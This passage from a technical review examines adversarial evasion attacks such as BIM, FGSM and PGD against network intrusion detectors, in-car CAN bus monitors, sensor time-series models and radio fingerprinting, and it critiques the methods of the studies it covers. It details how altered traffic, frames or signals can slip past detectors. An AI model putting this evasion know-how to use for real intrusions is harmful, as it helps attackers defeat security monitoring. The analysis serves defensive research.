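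Their explanation may also be wrong, in which case the robustness could be real. In a network with one hidden layer, each score is a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs:

z = v₁ · ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + v₂ · ReLU(w₂·x + b₂) + …

The gradient of z is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the neurons that are on. A neuron that is off rightly contributes nothing, because a small enough change to the input won't alter its output. If a later step switches the neuron on, BIM includes it in the next gradient. The gradient is zero only if every neuron is off or the contributions cancel. ReLU doesn't usually stop gradient attacks on images. Inception v3 uses ReLU, for example, and Dong and colleagues' BIM fooled that network every time.

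The study's confidence measurements also suggest that the attacks had usable gradients. Attacks on the shallow network often failed to change the label but greatly reduced the network's confidence, which a useless gradient would not have done. Confidence hardly fell on the deepest networks, although attacks on them succeeded more often.

That last result doesn't fit the paper's definition of a confidence drop, which is the fall in the probability of the correct label. By that definition, a network that switches from a confident right answer to a confident wrong one has a drop close to 1. The charts probably show the probability of whichever label the network ranked first. Under either reading, the attacks were moving the shallow network towards an error, but it is unclear whether a stronger attack would have caused one.

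### Conflicting results on activation functions

The two studies' results for ReLU conflict. On BoT-IoT, the network with SELU resisted attacks better than the one with ReLU. On CSE-CIC-IDS2018, ReLU was clearly more robust than ELU, which is SELU without its two scaling constants. The 2026 paper doesn't cite the 2019 one, so it doesn't explain the difference.

Gradient masking can't explain both results. For a neuron whose input is −1, the slope is 0 with ReLU, 0.37 with ELU and 0.65 with SELU. If a zero slope protects a network, SELU should have been the most vulnerable of the three.

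| | Ibitoye and colleagues | elShehaby and Matrawy |
|---|---|---|
| More robust | SELU | ReLU |
| Less robust | ReLU | ELU and tanh |
| Hidden layers | 3 | 1 to 5 |
| Features | 10 or 11 | 12 to 123 |
| Labels | 5 | Probably 2 |
| Also changed with the activation function | Starting weights and form of dropout | Nothing stated |
| ε | Not given | Several values up to 0.5 |

The 2026 result deserves more weight because it averages over many networks and budgets and changes one design choice at a time, while the 2019 result comes from one pair of small networks that differed in three ways. SELU's constants, the data or the starting weights could still matter. Training ReLU, ELU and SELU networks on both datasets with the same settings would test this and take little compute.

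### Adversarial training on traffic data

Other recent defence studies mostly leave BIM out. Gurung, Ghimire and Amsaad (2025), in *Enhancing IoT Intrusion Detection Systems through Adversarial Training*, used only FGSM. They trained the tree-based model XGBoost on NF-ToN-IoT-v2, an IoT dataset with more than 13 million flow records and ten labels. FGSM cut its accuracy from 95.4% to 39.4%. Adding FGSM examples to the training data raised accuracy under FGSM to 94.6%.

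The recovery looks almost complete, but the paper gives no value for ε. It also doesn't explain how FGSM was applied to decision trees, which have no usable gradient. The attack may have used a surrogate model, in which case the high score shows only that the retrained model handles the kind of changes included in its training data. Kurakin and colleagues' adversarially trained ImageNet network also did well on one-step examples but failed against BIM.

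The overall accuracy also doesn't show how poorly both models detect some attacks, even when the traffic data is unaltered. The original model detected only 30% of man-in-the-middle attacks, in which an intruder secretly relays messages between two parties, and the adversarially trained model detected 28%.

*Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (Nasir, Javed and colleagues, 2026) used UNSW-NB15, a dataset of general traffic. It tested FGSM, PGD and attacks transferred from another model, but not BIM. Its method, LARAR, adds several terms to adversarial training, including one based on how much an attack disturbs each layer of the network. The table gives accuracy at ε = 0.3.

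| Training | No attack | FGSM | PGD | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.2% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 15.3% |
| Adversarial | 94.9% | 27.0% | 28.7% | 38.3% |
| LARAR | 95.0% | 31.5% | 33.2% | 42.5% |

LARAR improves on the other two, but even the best network here did worse under attack than a detector that always gave the more common of the two labels, which would be right at least half the time.

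PGD was also weaker than FGSM on both defended networks. It took ten steps of 0.01 from a random point, so it could move each feature by at most 0.1 from there, although the allowed range was 0.6 wide. Rajhans and Khawarev's results on UNSW-NB15 showed the same kind of fault. Nasir and colleagues used the same short steps to make their training examples, so the networks were probably trained on weak attacks too.

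The layer-based term has a problem of its own. For each layer, it adds this to the loss:

0.3 · w · LVS

LVS is the relative change that an attack causes in the layer's outputs, and w is a trainable weight. Since LVS can't be negative, training can always lower the loss by lowering w. The two weights started at 1 and ended at about −19.3 and −19.1. Once w is negative, a larger change in the outputs lowers the loss, so the term rewards the sensitivity it was meant to reduce. Nasir and colleagues interpret the negative weights as stronger protection. LVS did fall during training, by 20% in one layer and 34% in the other, but once the weights had turned negative, other parts of the loss must have caused the decrease.

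### Detecting altered records

A different kind of defence tries to recognise altered records and leaves the detector as it is. Sharma, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of IoT Intrusion Detection via SHAP-based Attribution Fingerprinting*, tested one on CIC-IoT2023, which contains traffic from 105 real devices. SHAP is a method that divides a model's output among its input features:

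f(x) ≈ φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here φ₀ is the model's average output and each other φ is one feature's contribution. Altered records tend to have unusual contributions. For example, the time between packets ranked 33rd of 39 features on unaltered records and 2nd after FGSM.

The defence trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and rebuild the contributions of unaltered records. If the autoencoder rebuilds a new record's contributions badly, the defence flags that record as adversarial. Sharma and colleagues compared the defence with an adversarially trained version, using 10,000 altered records for each attack.

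| Attack | Altered records missed, SHAP defence | Altered records missed, adversarially trained version |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 52 | 1,023 |
| PGD | 0 | 790 |
| DeepFool | 96 | 3,351 |

The SHAP defence also wrongly flagged fewer unaltered records, 45 out of 10,000 compared with 265. But the method's equations use contributions only from malicious records. If the test also used only malicious records, those 45 were ordinary attacks, and the rate of false alarms on benign traffic is unknown.

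The paper doesn't give ε, so it is unclear how large or noticeable the changes were. Its table of contributions has identical values for FGSM and DeepFool across all 39 features. Two such different attacks are unlikely to produce identical values, so at least one column is probably wrong. The attacks targeted only the intrusion detector and ignored the autoencoder used to defend it. An attacker who knew about the autoencoder could add its error to the loss and use BIM to fool both at once. Defences for image classifiers have often failed under that kind of test.

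*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* (2026) reports a more modest result against attackers without access to the detector. Each attacker trained a substitute model and used it to generate traffic for an IoT network. Four detectors caught between 49% and 64% of this traffic on average without the defence, and between 60% and 70% with one version of it. The defence sometimes reduced detection. For example, it lowered the share caught by a decision-tree detector from 50% to 39% when the attacker's substitute model was a random forest.

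| Study | Traffic | BIM tested | Other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| elShehaby and Matrawy | General | Yes | FGSM, PGD |
| Sharma and colleagues | IoT | No | FGSM, PGD, DeepFool |
| Gurung and colleagues | IoT | No | FGSM |
| Nasir and colleagues | General | No | FGSM, PGD, transfer |
| *Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* | IoT | No | Traffic generated with substitute models |

The missing BIM tests matter most where FGSM was the only gradient attack. A properly configured PGD covers much the same ground as BIM.

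## Vehicle networks, sensors and device identification

Researchers have also run BIM on the bytes that a car's computers exchange, readings from engines and meters, and radio signals. These data come more directly from physical devices than flow records do. Clipping keeps the numbers within set limits in each case, but even a small change in the numbers can represent a large physical change.

### Messages inside a car

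A modern car contains dozens of small computers, called electronic control units, that run its engine, brakes, steering and lights. Most communicate over the Controller Area Network (CAN) bus, a shared connection designed in the 1980s. Each unit sends short messages, called frames, to all the others. A frame has an identifier, a length code and up to eight data bytes, known as the payload. The bus has no encryption and no way to verify the sender, so an intruder who controls one unit can send frames that look genuine.

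In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) tested five detectors on ROAD, a dataset recorded from a real car running on a test stand. They used 1,551,508 frames, of which 3.2% were malicious. Some malicious frames carried random payloads, while others forced a false speedometer reading or switched the reverse lights on or off. Four detectors were tree models: a decision tree, a random forest, XGBoost and extra trees, which is similar to a random forest but more randomized. The fifth was a neural network with four hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The detectors classified frames individually, using only the eight payload bytes in each frame.

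Hossain and Moriano used the FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, with an ε of 1 or 5 per byte. They changed only the payload, because control units accept only certain identifiers and lengths. They clipped each altered byte to between 0 and 255, much as one would clip a brightness value in an image, then converted it to a whole number. They computed the gradients on the neural network and reused the altered frames against the tree models, so the results for the trees measure how well the attacks transfer from the neural network.

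### Missed attacks

Even on the unaltered test set, the tree models missed about 11% of malicious frames and the neural network missed 25%.

The "reverse light on" attack allows the cleanest comparison because the counts before and after alteration both cover 15,195 malicious frames. The table shows how many each detector missed. FGSM and BIM gave the same count at both values of ε.

| Detector | No alteration | FGSM | BIM | PGD, ε = 1 | PGD, ε = 5 |
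|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 273 | 273 | 273 | 8,936 | 14,433 |
| Random forest | 258 | 258 | 258 | 5,961 | 14,075 |
| Extra trees | 273 | 273 | 273 | 2,210 | 7,644 |
| XGBoost | 324 | 324 | 324 | 8,127 | 14,186 |
| Neural network | 1,674 | 1,665 | 1,665 | 3,140 | 6,916 |

FGSM and BIM also produced identical counts of missed frames for every other attack type, detector and ε in the study. Raising ε from 1 to 5 changed the count only for extra trees on the speedometer attack, where it fell from 276 to 112.

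This pattern is consistent with a zero gradient, although Hossain and Moriano do not draw that conclusion. With a zero gradient, FGSM and BIM would return the frame unchanged at any ε, while PGD's random start would still change it. Rounding can't explain the pattern, because an FGSM step of 1 or 5 is already a whole number. The detectors were not insensitive to such small changes either, since PGD at ε = 1 made the decision tree miss more than half the frames.

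The paper's other measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), complicates this explanation. MCC is 1 for perfect classification and 0 for guessing. Hossain and Moriano computed it on malicious and benign frames together, but counted missed attacks and false alarms in separate runs on each kind. For the decision tree on "reverse light on" with FGSM at ε = 1, the separate counts imply an MCC of about 0.93, but the paper reports 0.117. FGSM must therefore have changed many frames in the mixed run. If the network had been too confident to provide a gradient, the attack would have stalled in that run too, so the fault may lie in how the separate runs were set up.

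Either way, the counts for FGSM and BIM are poor evidence of robustness. PGD's success may also depend less on gradients than it seems. At ε = 5, it made three of the tree models miss 93% to 95% of the frames, but the neural network, which it attacked directly, missed only 46%. This could happen if the trees fail when their inputs change at random. Testing the detectors on frames with random changes of up to ε would check this.

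Two of the paper's stronger conclusions rest on weak comparisons. It describes every detector as vulnerable on "reverse light off" because the attack success rate exceeded 43%, but the tree models had already missed about 43% of those frames before any alteration. It also reports that the neural network failed completely on altered frames with a false engine temperature, but that result covers only six frames, and the network had missed all 88 unaltered ones.

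### False alarms

An attacker might instead want the detector to raise an alarm over harmless traffic, so that the car responds to an attack that isn't happening or its owner stops trusting the detector. Hossain and Moriano found that at most 1.8% of altered benign frames raised an alarm in any condition they tested. The counts under FGSM and BIM were again identical, so only the PGD results give much support for robustness.

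Aloraini and Javed (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks in Intrusion Detection Systems*, had found far more false alarms with the same five kinds of detector. They altered all 14,237,958 benign frames in the Car Hacking dataset, which was also recorded from a real car. Their detectors used each frame's identifier and length as well as its payload, but the attacks could change only the payload. The table gives the share of altered benign frames that raised an alarm at ε = 5.

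| Detector | FGSM | BIM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 39% | 25% | 8% |
| Decision tree | 68% | 50% | 17% |
| Random forest | 66% | 52% | 8% |
| Extra trees | 64% | 36% | 0.8% |
| XGBoost | 49% | 39% | 3% |

Before these frames were altered, the neural network raised 914 false alarms on them and the tree models at most one. An attack designed for decision trees succeeded 89% of the time against the single tree, even more often than FGSM.

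FGSM beat BIM, and BIM beat PGD, for every detector at both values of ε. This reverses the order expected when the attacker has full access to the neural network, and it also contrasts with the 2026 study, where PGD led. Aloraini and Javed suggest that FGSM and BIM made more noticeable changes than PGD. They used a step size of 0.1, so BIM needs at least 50 steps to move a byte by 5, but the paper doesn't give the number of steps. BIM must have taken more than ten, because with ten or fewer it could not have moved a byte by more than 1, and its results at the two values of ε would have been the same. It is still unclear whether the iterated attacks took enough steps.

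Steps of 0.1 also produce fractional values, which a CAN frame can't carry. Aloraini and Javed describe clipping the bytes to the range 0 to 255 but don't mention rounding them, so some of their BIM and PGD examples may not correspond to any real frame. FGSM avoids this because it moves each byte by a whole number.

The two studies differ in their data, features, labels and probably their attack settings, and neither isolates the cause of the gap in false alarms. *Adversarial Attacks on Intrusion Detection Systems in In-Vehicle Networks* (Aloraini, Javed and Rana, 2024) suggests that the choice of detector matters too. The attack in that paper cut a basic detector's F1 score from 95% to 38%, but a more advanced detector's score fell only from 97% to 79%.

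Even a low rate of false alarms could be a nuisance in a car. *SDN-Based False Data Detection With Its Mitigation and Machine Learning Robustness* (Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2025) used a recording from a Kia Soul in which five types of message alone accounted for about 500 frames per second. Hossain and Moriano's decision tree flagged 0.2% of unaltered benign frames, which at that rate would mean about one false alarm per second.

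### What one unit of a byte means

Dang and colleagues also list how the Kia's payload bits translate into physical quantities:

signal = offset + scale × raw value

A quantity that needs more precision than one byte allows uses two bytes. Its raw value is 256 times the high byte plus the low byte, so raising the high byte by 1 changes the value 256 times as much as raising the low byte by 1. The table applies this to four of the signals.

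| Signal | Bytes | Scale | Change if a byte moves by 1 | Change if a byte moves by 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering-wheel angle | 2 | 0.1° | 0.1° or 25.6° | 0.5° or 128° |
| Engine speed | 2 | 0.25 rpm | 0.25 or 64 rpm | 1.25 or 320 rpm |
| Vehicle speed | 1 | 1 km/h | 1 km/h | 5 km/h |
| Engine temperature | 1 | 0.75 °C | 0.75 °C | 3.75 °C |

An ε of 1 is therefore negligible for engine temperature but can change the reported steering angle by more than 25 degrees. Some bytes don't hold a quantity. The Kia's brake status takes up two bits of a byte, so the smallest change can switch it to another state. Its steering frames also contain a message counter and a checksum, a short code computed from the rest of the data. An attack that treats these as ordinary numbers produces a frame that a control unit could reject as corrupt, even though every byte is between 0 and 255.

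Other manufacturers lay out their frames differently, so these figures don't transfer directly to the car in ROAD. But the same problem affects any attack that gives every payload byte the same ε. Hossain and Moriano acknowledge that their limits don't guarantee an altered frame keeps its meaning. If an altered "reverse light on" frame no longer switches on the light, a detector that labels it benign hasn't missed a working attack.

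*Statistical Detection of Adversarial examples in Blockchain-based Federated Forest In-vehicle Network Intrusion* (2022) criticises an earlier CAN study for using an ε of 5, which it calls very high and possibly forbidden by the CAN specification. Its own experiments used an ε of at most 0.5, but they changed the timing of identifiers, not payloads. A limit that low would be useless for whole-number bytes, because rounding to the nearest integer would undo any change smaller than half a unit. A separate limit for each signal, in physical units, would be more meaningful than a lower ε for every byte.

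### Attacks on decoded vehicle signals

Dang and colleagues decoded the bytes before classifying them with an LSTM, which took 20 signals over ten-second windows. They inserted one second of false engine and battery readings into half of the 1,894 windows, then used FGSM and BIM to hide these insertions from the detector. They set ε to 13 and ran BIM for 20 steps of 0.65, so a value could change by the full 13 only if every step moved it in the same direction.

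Under the L∞ norm, FGSM and BIM both succeeded 99% of the time, a rate too high for BIM to show an advantage. Under the L2 norm, FGSM succeeded 63% of the time and BIM 68%. That is a difference of about five windows, since the test set had only 189 and about half of them contained false data.

The budget is also hard to interpret. If the detector took the decoded values without further scaling, as the description suggests, an ε of 13 allows changes of 13 km/h in vehicle speed, 13 rpm in engine speed and 13 volts in battery voltage, which is roughly the whole voltage of a car battery. It also allows a change of 13 in a brake status that ranges only from 0 to 3. Clipping to the ε-box does not prevent this, so the attack would also need a separate range for each signal.

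The paper gives the straight-line size of FGSM's changes as 2,199,559, which is an error. FGSM altered an average of about 17,200 values per window by at most 13 each, so the distance can't exceed about 1,705. Both this figure and BIM's make sense as squared distances, which would make the typical distances about 1,480 for FGSM and 1,200 for BIM. BIM would then have achieved the same success rate with a change about a fifth smaller.

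Retraining the detector on FGSM examples that were hard for it to classify raised its accuracy to more than 99% under the L2 versions of FGSM and BIM, from 37% and 32% respectively. Retraining on ordinary BIM examples, without selecting the hard ones, left accuracy at 25% under DeepFool, so high accuracy under BIM didn't guarantee robustness to a different attack.

### Sensor readings over time

A time series is a list of measurements in order, such as a household's electricity use every two minutes. BIM changes each measurement as it would a pixel. In *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Neural Networks for Time Series Classification*, Ismail Fawaz, Forestier and colleagues (2019) trained a convolutional network on each of 85 public datasets, including engine noise, electricity use and light spectra of food. They then attacked each network using BIM with ε = 0.1 and CleverHans' default settings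 for the other parameters.

FGSM reduced accuracy by an average of 43.2% and BIM by 56.9%. In a statistical test across the datasets, the probability of a difference this consistent arising by chance was less than one in a trillion. On FordA, where the network diagnoses a fault from 500 measurements of engine noise, FGSM reduced accuracy by 57.9% and BIM by 70.2%. With a larger ε, BIM brought accuracy on FordA close to zero, while FGSM became less effective, as can happen when its single long step overshoots.

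The altered series also transferred to a network with a different design, whose accuracy fell by 38.2% under FGSM and 42.8% under BIM. BIM transferred better than FGSM here, contrary to the early results on ImageNet. The larger step size may explain the difference. CleverHans' default α is 0.05, so two steps in the same direction reach the edge of a box with ε = 0.1, whereas the image studies used much shorter steps relative to ε.

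Short series were harder to attack, as the arithmetic for linear models predicts. A dataset of Italian electricity demand, with only 24 measurements per series, was the second most resistant of the 85. In one example, FGSM needed an ε of at least 0.3 to change the label.

Ismail Fawaz and colleagues clip each measurement to within ε of its original value but don't limit the overall range, so the attack can produce negative electricity use for an appliance that is switched off. Whether such impossible values matter depends on what the attacker controls. Someone who edits a stored food spectrum to pass off cheap coffee beans as expensive ones only needs a plausible file, while someone who tampers with a sensor has to make it give the altered readings in the right order and at the right times.

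### Predicting when an engine will fail

Mode and Hoque (2020), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Deep Learning Based Prognostics (Extended Version)*, attacked networks that predict how long an aircraft engine can run before it fails, which is a number instead of a label. The data came from NASA's simulated turbofan engines. Seven of each engine's 21 sensors give constant readings, so the networks used normalised readings from the other 14. The attacks used ε = 0.3, and BIM took 100 steps of 0.003.

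The usual measure of error here is the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and true lifetimes. Mode and Hoque report the increases under attack as percentages, which give approximately these errors for 37 engines:

| Network | No attack | FGSM | BIM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 7.9 | 26.2 | 39.1 |
| LSTM | 5.8 | 19.5 | 32.1 |
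| GRU (a simpler relative of the LSTM) | 5.8 | 17.0 | 31.5 |

BIM produced larger errors than FGSM on all three networks and in all six transfers between them. For example, series altered to attack the convolutional network gave the GRU an error of 12.2 with FGSM and 24.1 with BIM.

An untargeted attack on a predicted number has a peculiarity that classifiers don't share. Suppose the loss is the squared error, where f(x) is the predicted lifetime and y the true one. Its gradient is:

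∇ₓJ = 2 · (f(x) − y) · ∇ₓf(x)

The first factor is positive when the network overestimates an engine's lifetime and negative when it underestimates it, so the attack pushes the prediction further in the direction of the existing error. For one engine, the predicted lifetime fell from 132 hours to 97 with FGSM and 78 with BIM, which would bring maintenance forward. An attacker who wants to delay maintenance until the engine fails would do better to follow the sign of ∇ₓf(x), which always points towards a longer predicted lifetime.

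Mode and Hoque call their changes stealthy because the altered readings often stay within the sensors' normal limits. But they don't say how they normalised the data, so an ε of 0.3 could mean 30% of a sensor's range or 0.3 standard deviations. Clipping treats each sensor separately, so the attack can raise a temperature while lowering a pressure that would normally rise with it. An engineer or a simple consistency check might notice this even if each reading looks normal.

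### Identifying devices by their radio signals

Small differences in components cause radio transmitters of the same model to distort their signals in slightly different ways. A neural network can learn to recognise each transmitter's distortion as a fingerprint. Such a system could check the identity of cheap connected devices without passwords or extra hardware. *Adversarial attacks and defenses on ML- and hardware-based IoT device fingerprinting* (2022) lists BIM among the evasion attacks that could help a malicious device pass for a legitimate one.

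Bao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on DL-Based IoT Device Identification*, trained a network to distinguish eight power amplifiers of the same model, using 200 signal samples from each. They connected the amplifiers to the receiver by cable, which removed the effects of over-the-air transmission. FGSM, BIM, PGD and the momentum attack all lowered accuracy as ε grew. When there was little noise, accuracy fell towards 12.5%, the rate expected from guessing.

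BIM and the other iterated attacks beat FGSM at small ε, but FGSM overtook them as ε grew. In noisy signals with a step size of 0.0004, this happened once ε passed 0.003. Bao and colleagues attribute the reversal to noise that disturbs the gradients, but the step size is a simpler possible explanation. If BIM ran for CleverHans' default of ten steps, it could move a value by at most 0.004, however large ε became, while FGSM could move it by the full ε. This would also explain why larger steps strengthened the iterated attacks, why attacks with smaller steps stopped improving at a lower ε, and why FGSM also overtook the iterated attacks in cleaner signals.

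In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested ten devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. They received the signals over the air from two metres away. They call their iterated attack PGD and describe it as having a random start, but their listed algorithm begins at the original signal, which makes it BIM. The listing also clips to α instead of ε, which would limit the total change to the size of one step. The experiments used the CleverHans code, so this misprint probably didn't affect them.

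Instead of ε, the paper reports the power of the change relative to the power of the signal, in decibels:

PSR = 10 · log₁₀(P_change / P_signal)

When the change had about 1/250,000 of the signal's power (−54 dB), FGSM fooled a convolutional network on 87.2% of packets and the iterated attack fooled it on 96.2%. Random noise of the same power had almost no effect. At a thousandth of the signal's power (−30 dB), the iterated attack cut accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2%.

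Impersonating a particular device took much more power. At −30 dB, the network attributed only 21.3% of packets to the device the attacker chose. The share rose to 71.6% at −25 dB and 98.9% at −5 dB, though at that last level the change has almost a third of the signal's power. These targeted results matter more than the 96.2% for an intruder who needs to pass as a specific authorised device.

However, the power figures do not describe a real transmission, because Ma and colleagues changed the network's input, a processed picture of how the signal's frequencies vary over time, rather than transmitting an altered radio wave. A small change to that picture may not correspond to a weak radio signal, and there may be no transmitter that could produce it.

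They also consider FGSM and PGD impractical over the air because both need a new calculation for every packet, an objection that also applies to BIM. They therefore tested a universal perturbation, a single change computed in advance and added to every packet. It was less efficient than attacks tailored to each packet, but it fooled a convolutional network on 81.7% of packets even when the attacker computed it using different devices and a different network. With enough power, its success rate levelled off at 90%, because the network then attributed every packet to the same one of the ten devices, which was correct for that device's own packets.

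## From altered records to real traffic and real attackers

Most experiments on network data let the attack change every number in a flow record, but an intruder controls only the packets they send. A successful BIM attack on a dataset therefore matters to a network operator only if real traffic could produce the altered record and someone has a reason to send that traffic.

### Impossible records inside the ε-ball

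An ε-ball suits digital images because each pixel can take any brightness level, regardless of its neighbours' values. The features of a flow record depend on one another, so the ε-ball around a flow record contains impossible records.

Suppose a record summarises several connections whose durations have a minimum of 0.50 seconds, a mean of 0.52 and a maximum of 0.53. With ε = 0.05, an attack might change these values by +0.05, −0.05 and −0.05, giving a minimum of 0.55, a mean of 0.47 and a maximum of 0.48. BIM's clipping does not alter this record, because each value is still within 0.05 of its original. But no traffic can produce it, because the shortest connection would be longer than the longest one. FGSM usually ends at a corner of the box of allowed values, and BIM often does too. Here the box has eight corners, and four of them put the three durations in an impossible order.

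Fractional protocol codes and packet counts are just as impossible. Other features aren't up to the sender, who can't choose how many bytes a server returns and has to use the port the server listens on.

Besides including records that no traffic can produce, the ε-ball around a flow record leaves out some that an intruder could produce easily. An intruder who can wait might double the duration of a flow, for example, while ε might allow a change of only a few per cent.

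### The problem-space framework

Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, formalize what an attack on real objects requires. They write z for the object, such as a program or a document, and φ for the function that turns it into features, so that x = φ(z). BIM finds a change δ to the features. The attacker must then find a real object whose features are x + δ, which is called the inverse feature-mapping problem.

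For software, φ usually has no inverse and no derivative. Flow records have the same difficulty, because many different packet sequences give the same duration and packet count.

The framework has four kinds of constraint. The last column of the table applies them to network traffic.

| Constraint | Meaning | Example in network traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Available transformations | The changes the attacker is able to make | A sender can delay their own packets but can't remove the server's replies |
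| Preserved semantics | The object still does its job | A port scan still finds the open ports |
| Plausibility | The object looks genuine to a person who inspects it | An analyst sees nothing odd in the packet contents |
| Robustness to preprocessing | The change survives any clean-up before classification | The extra packets are still there after the monitor discards malformed ones |

Meeting these constraints usually changes features that the attacker had no wish to change. Pierazzi and colleagues call them side-effect features and write them as η:

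φ(z′) = x + δ + η

Here z′ is the altered object. If a sender adds a packet to raise the forward count, the server may acknowledge it, which raises the backward count and also changes the byte totals and rates. These extra changes don't follow the gradient, so they may help the attack or weaken it. Pierazzi and colleagues compare this with projection, because the real-world constraints move the attack back to the nearest feasible point, much as clipping does. Unlike BIM's box, the boundary of what real objects can do generally has no simple formula, so the attacker can't calculate η in advance.

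They also prove one necessary and one sufficient condition for problem-space attacks. A problem-space attack can exist only if a feature-space attack exists within the constraints that real objects impose on the features. If one does, and the attacker also knows how to make every allowed feature change in a real object, then a problem-space attack exists. Digital images meet both conditions because an attacker can set each pixel independently.

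A successful BIM attack on flow records meets at most the first condition, and only if the altered record is valid. A real attack may still be possible when BIM fails, because the theorem uses the limits on changing real objects, and those limits can allow changes well outside a small ε-ball.

Real objects can still be easy to attack. In experiments with 170,000 Android apps, Pierazzi and colleagues attacked DREBIN, a well-known linear malware classifier whose features record which components an app contains. With full knowledge of the detector, their attack copied working code from harmless apps into malicious ones and removed nothing, so the malicious functions stayed intact. It took a few minutes per app and evaded both DREBIN and a version hardened against such attacks. *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning* (2022), a case study of Windows malware, likewise concludes that gradients remain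 useful on handcrafted features if the attacker can make the resulting changes in practice.

An attacker can finish and test an app before releasing it, but a flow record is complete only when the flow ends. The sender has to choose delays and packet sizes before knowing how the server will respond. Nasr and colleagues studied a "blind" attacker who alters live traffic without knowing what the later packets will be.

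### Adding constraints to the attack

The simplest constraint is to fix the features that the attacker can't control. In BIM's notation, M is a list with a 1 for each feature the attacker can change and a 0 for each of the others:

X_{N+1} = Clip_{X,ε}{ X_N + α · M · sign(∇ₓJ(X_N, y)) }

This keeps the protocol and the server's replies unchanged, but related features can still become inconsistent, such as a duration and the packet rate that depends on it. The experimenter can also prevent the attack from changing the rate directly, then recompute it from the altered duration.

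A second approach projects the altered record onto the set of valid records. In the example with three durations, the nearest valid record to (0.55, 0.47, 0.48) is (0.50, 0.50, 0.50), where all the connections are equally long. Suppose the loss rises by one unit for each second added to the minimum or taken off the mean or the maximum. The predicted gain in loss is then 0.15 for the impossible record and only 0.05 for the projected one.

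The best valid records in the box, such as (0.48, 0.48, 0.48), have a gain of 0.07, less than half of the unconstrained gain. An attack that takes small steps and projects after each one will reach them, while an attack that ignores the constraint and repairs the record at the end reaches a gain of only 0.05. On constrained data, iterating therefore helps an attack find better valid records as well as follow a curved loss.

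Projection can only enforce the rules that the experimenter has written down. The third approach avoids this limit by altering the packets themselves and running the monitoring software again, so the features are automatically consistent. This is the most convincing test, but also the most laborious. The gradient doesn't pass through the monitoring software, so the search has to approximate the gradient or try changes and keep those that work. Somebody also has to check that the altered traffic still works as an attack.

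### A black-box test on IoT traffic

*Targeted Adversarial Traffic Generation* combines the first two approaches. It divides 13 common flow features into groups according to what an outside attacker can do:

| Group | Features |
|---|---|
| The sender can change them | Duration, packets sent, bytes sent |
| They follow from other features | Total packets, total bytes, and three packet rates |
| The attack leaves them fixed | Packets received, bytes received, protocol, source port, destination port |

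The attack resembles BIM but uses no gradient. M_b is the average of the benign records, x₀ is a malicious record and c is a small constant. In round t, the attack computes:

x_t = Project[ x₀ + c · t · ‖M_b − x₀‖ · sign(M_b − x₀) ]

The attack moves features toward typical benign traffic instead of following the sign of the gradient, so it also works on decision trees. It changes only the three features in the first group and tries all seven combinations of them, for up to ten rounds. After each change, it checks whether the attacker's own substitute model now classifies the record as benign. The attacker never queries the real detector and relies on records that fool the substitute also fooling the detector.

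Many altered records still evaded detection under these constraints. With the XGBoost detector, the detection rate for distributed denial-of-service traffic fell from 100% to 14% on BoT-IoT and from 96% to 38% on ToN-IoT, another dataset of simulated smart-device traffic. For backdoor attacks, it fell from over 90% to under 10% with all four types of detector. On ToN-IoT, the average change in duration ranged from 0.10 to 1.05 seconds, depending on the attack. Most of the denial-of-service records that evaded detection differed from the originals only in duration.

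These results count against the idea that realistic constraints make detectors safe. They don't show how much the constraints hinder the attacker, because the study didn't include the same attack without them. Comparing these results with the earlier white-box results wouldn't show this either, because the earlier attacks had access to gradients, targeted different detectors and were mostly counted as successful if they produced any wrong label.

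The test also gives the attacker an advantage. Attacker and defender each received half of the same dataset, so the substitute model learned from traffic recorded on the network that the detector was protecting. A real outsider would have to build a similar network, and its traffic might not match.

Despite the paper's title, the algorithm takes in a flow record and returns another flow record. The paper explains how a sender could delay, add or pad packets to match, but its reported results come from altered records. Adding one second to a flow may also weaken the attack. A flood that sends 100 packets in 0.1 seconds has a rate of 1,000 packets per second, and spreading the same packets over 1.1 seconds cuts that to about 91. The attacker could open more connections to compensate, but the detector would then have more flows to inspect. The projection checks that a record is consistent, but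 it can't check whether the attack would still take down the victim's server.

Treating the server's replies as fixed is also a simplification, because extra packets from the sender can trigger extra replies. Replaying the altered traffic against a test server would measure both the extra replies and the strength of the flood.

### What phishers do to an image classifier

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues asked whether anyone outside research uses such methods. The team came from universities and companies including Meta and Norton. They first searched the public AI Incident Database, which then held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results, and "adversarial machine learning" returned six.

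They then looked at a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. The detector uses several image classifiers to examine a page's logos, forms and general look, so it is the kind of target BIM was designed for. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages. For the 40 most imitated websites, it could not confidently classify 9,174 pages and passed them to human analysts.

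Two of the researchers went through about 4,600 of these pages until they found 100 that could be adversarial examples. Most of the others were unlike anything in the training data. The table lists the most common tricks in the 100, some of which contained more than one.

| Trick | Pages |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
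| No logo | 13 |
| A different logo | 12 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Attackers can fool a detector without computing a gradient. Phishers have blurred and cropped images for decades to defeat software that reads the text in them, and these tricks still confused a modern detector.

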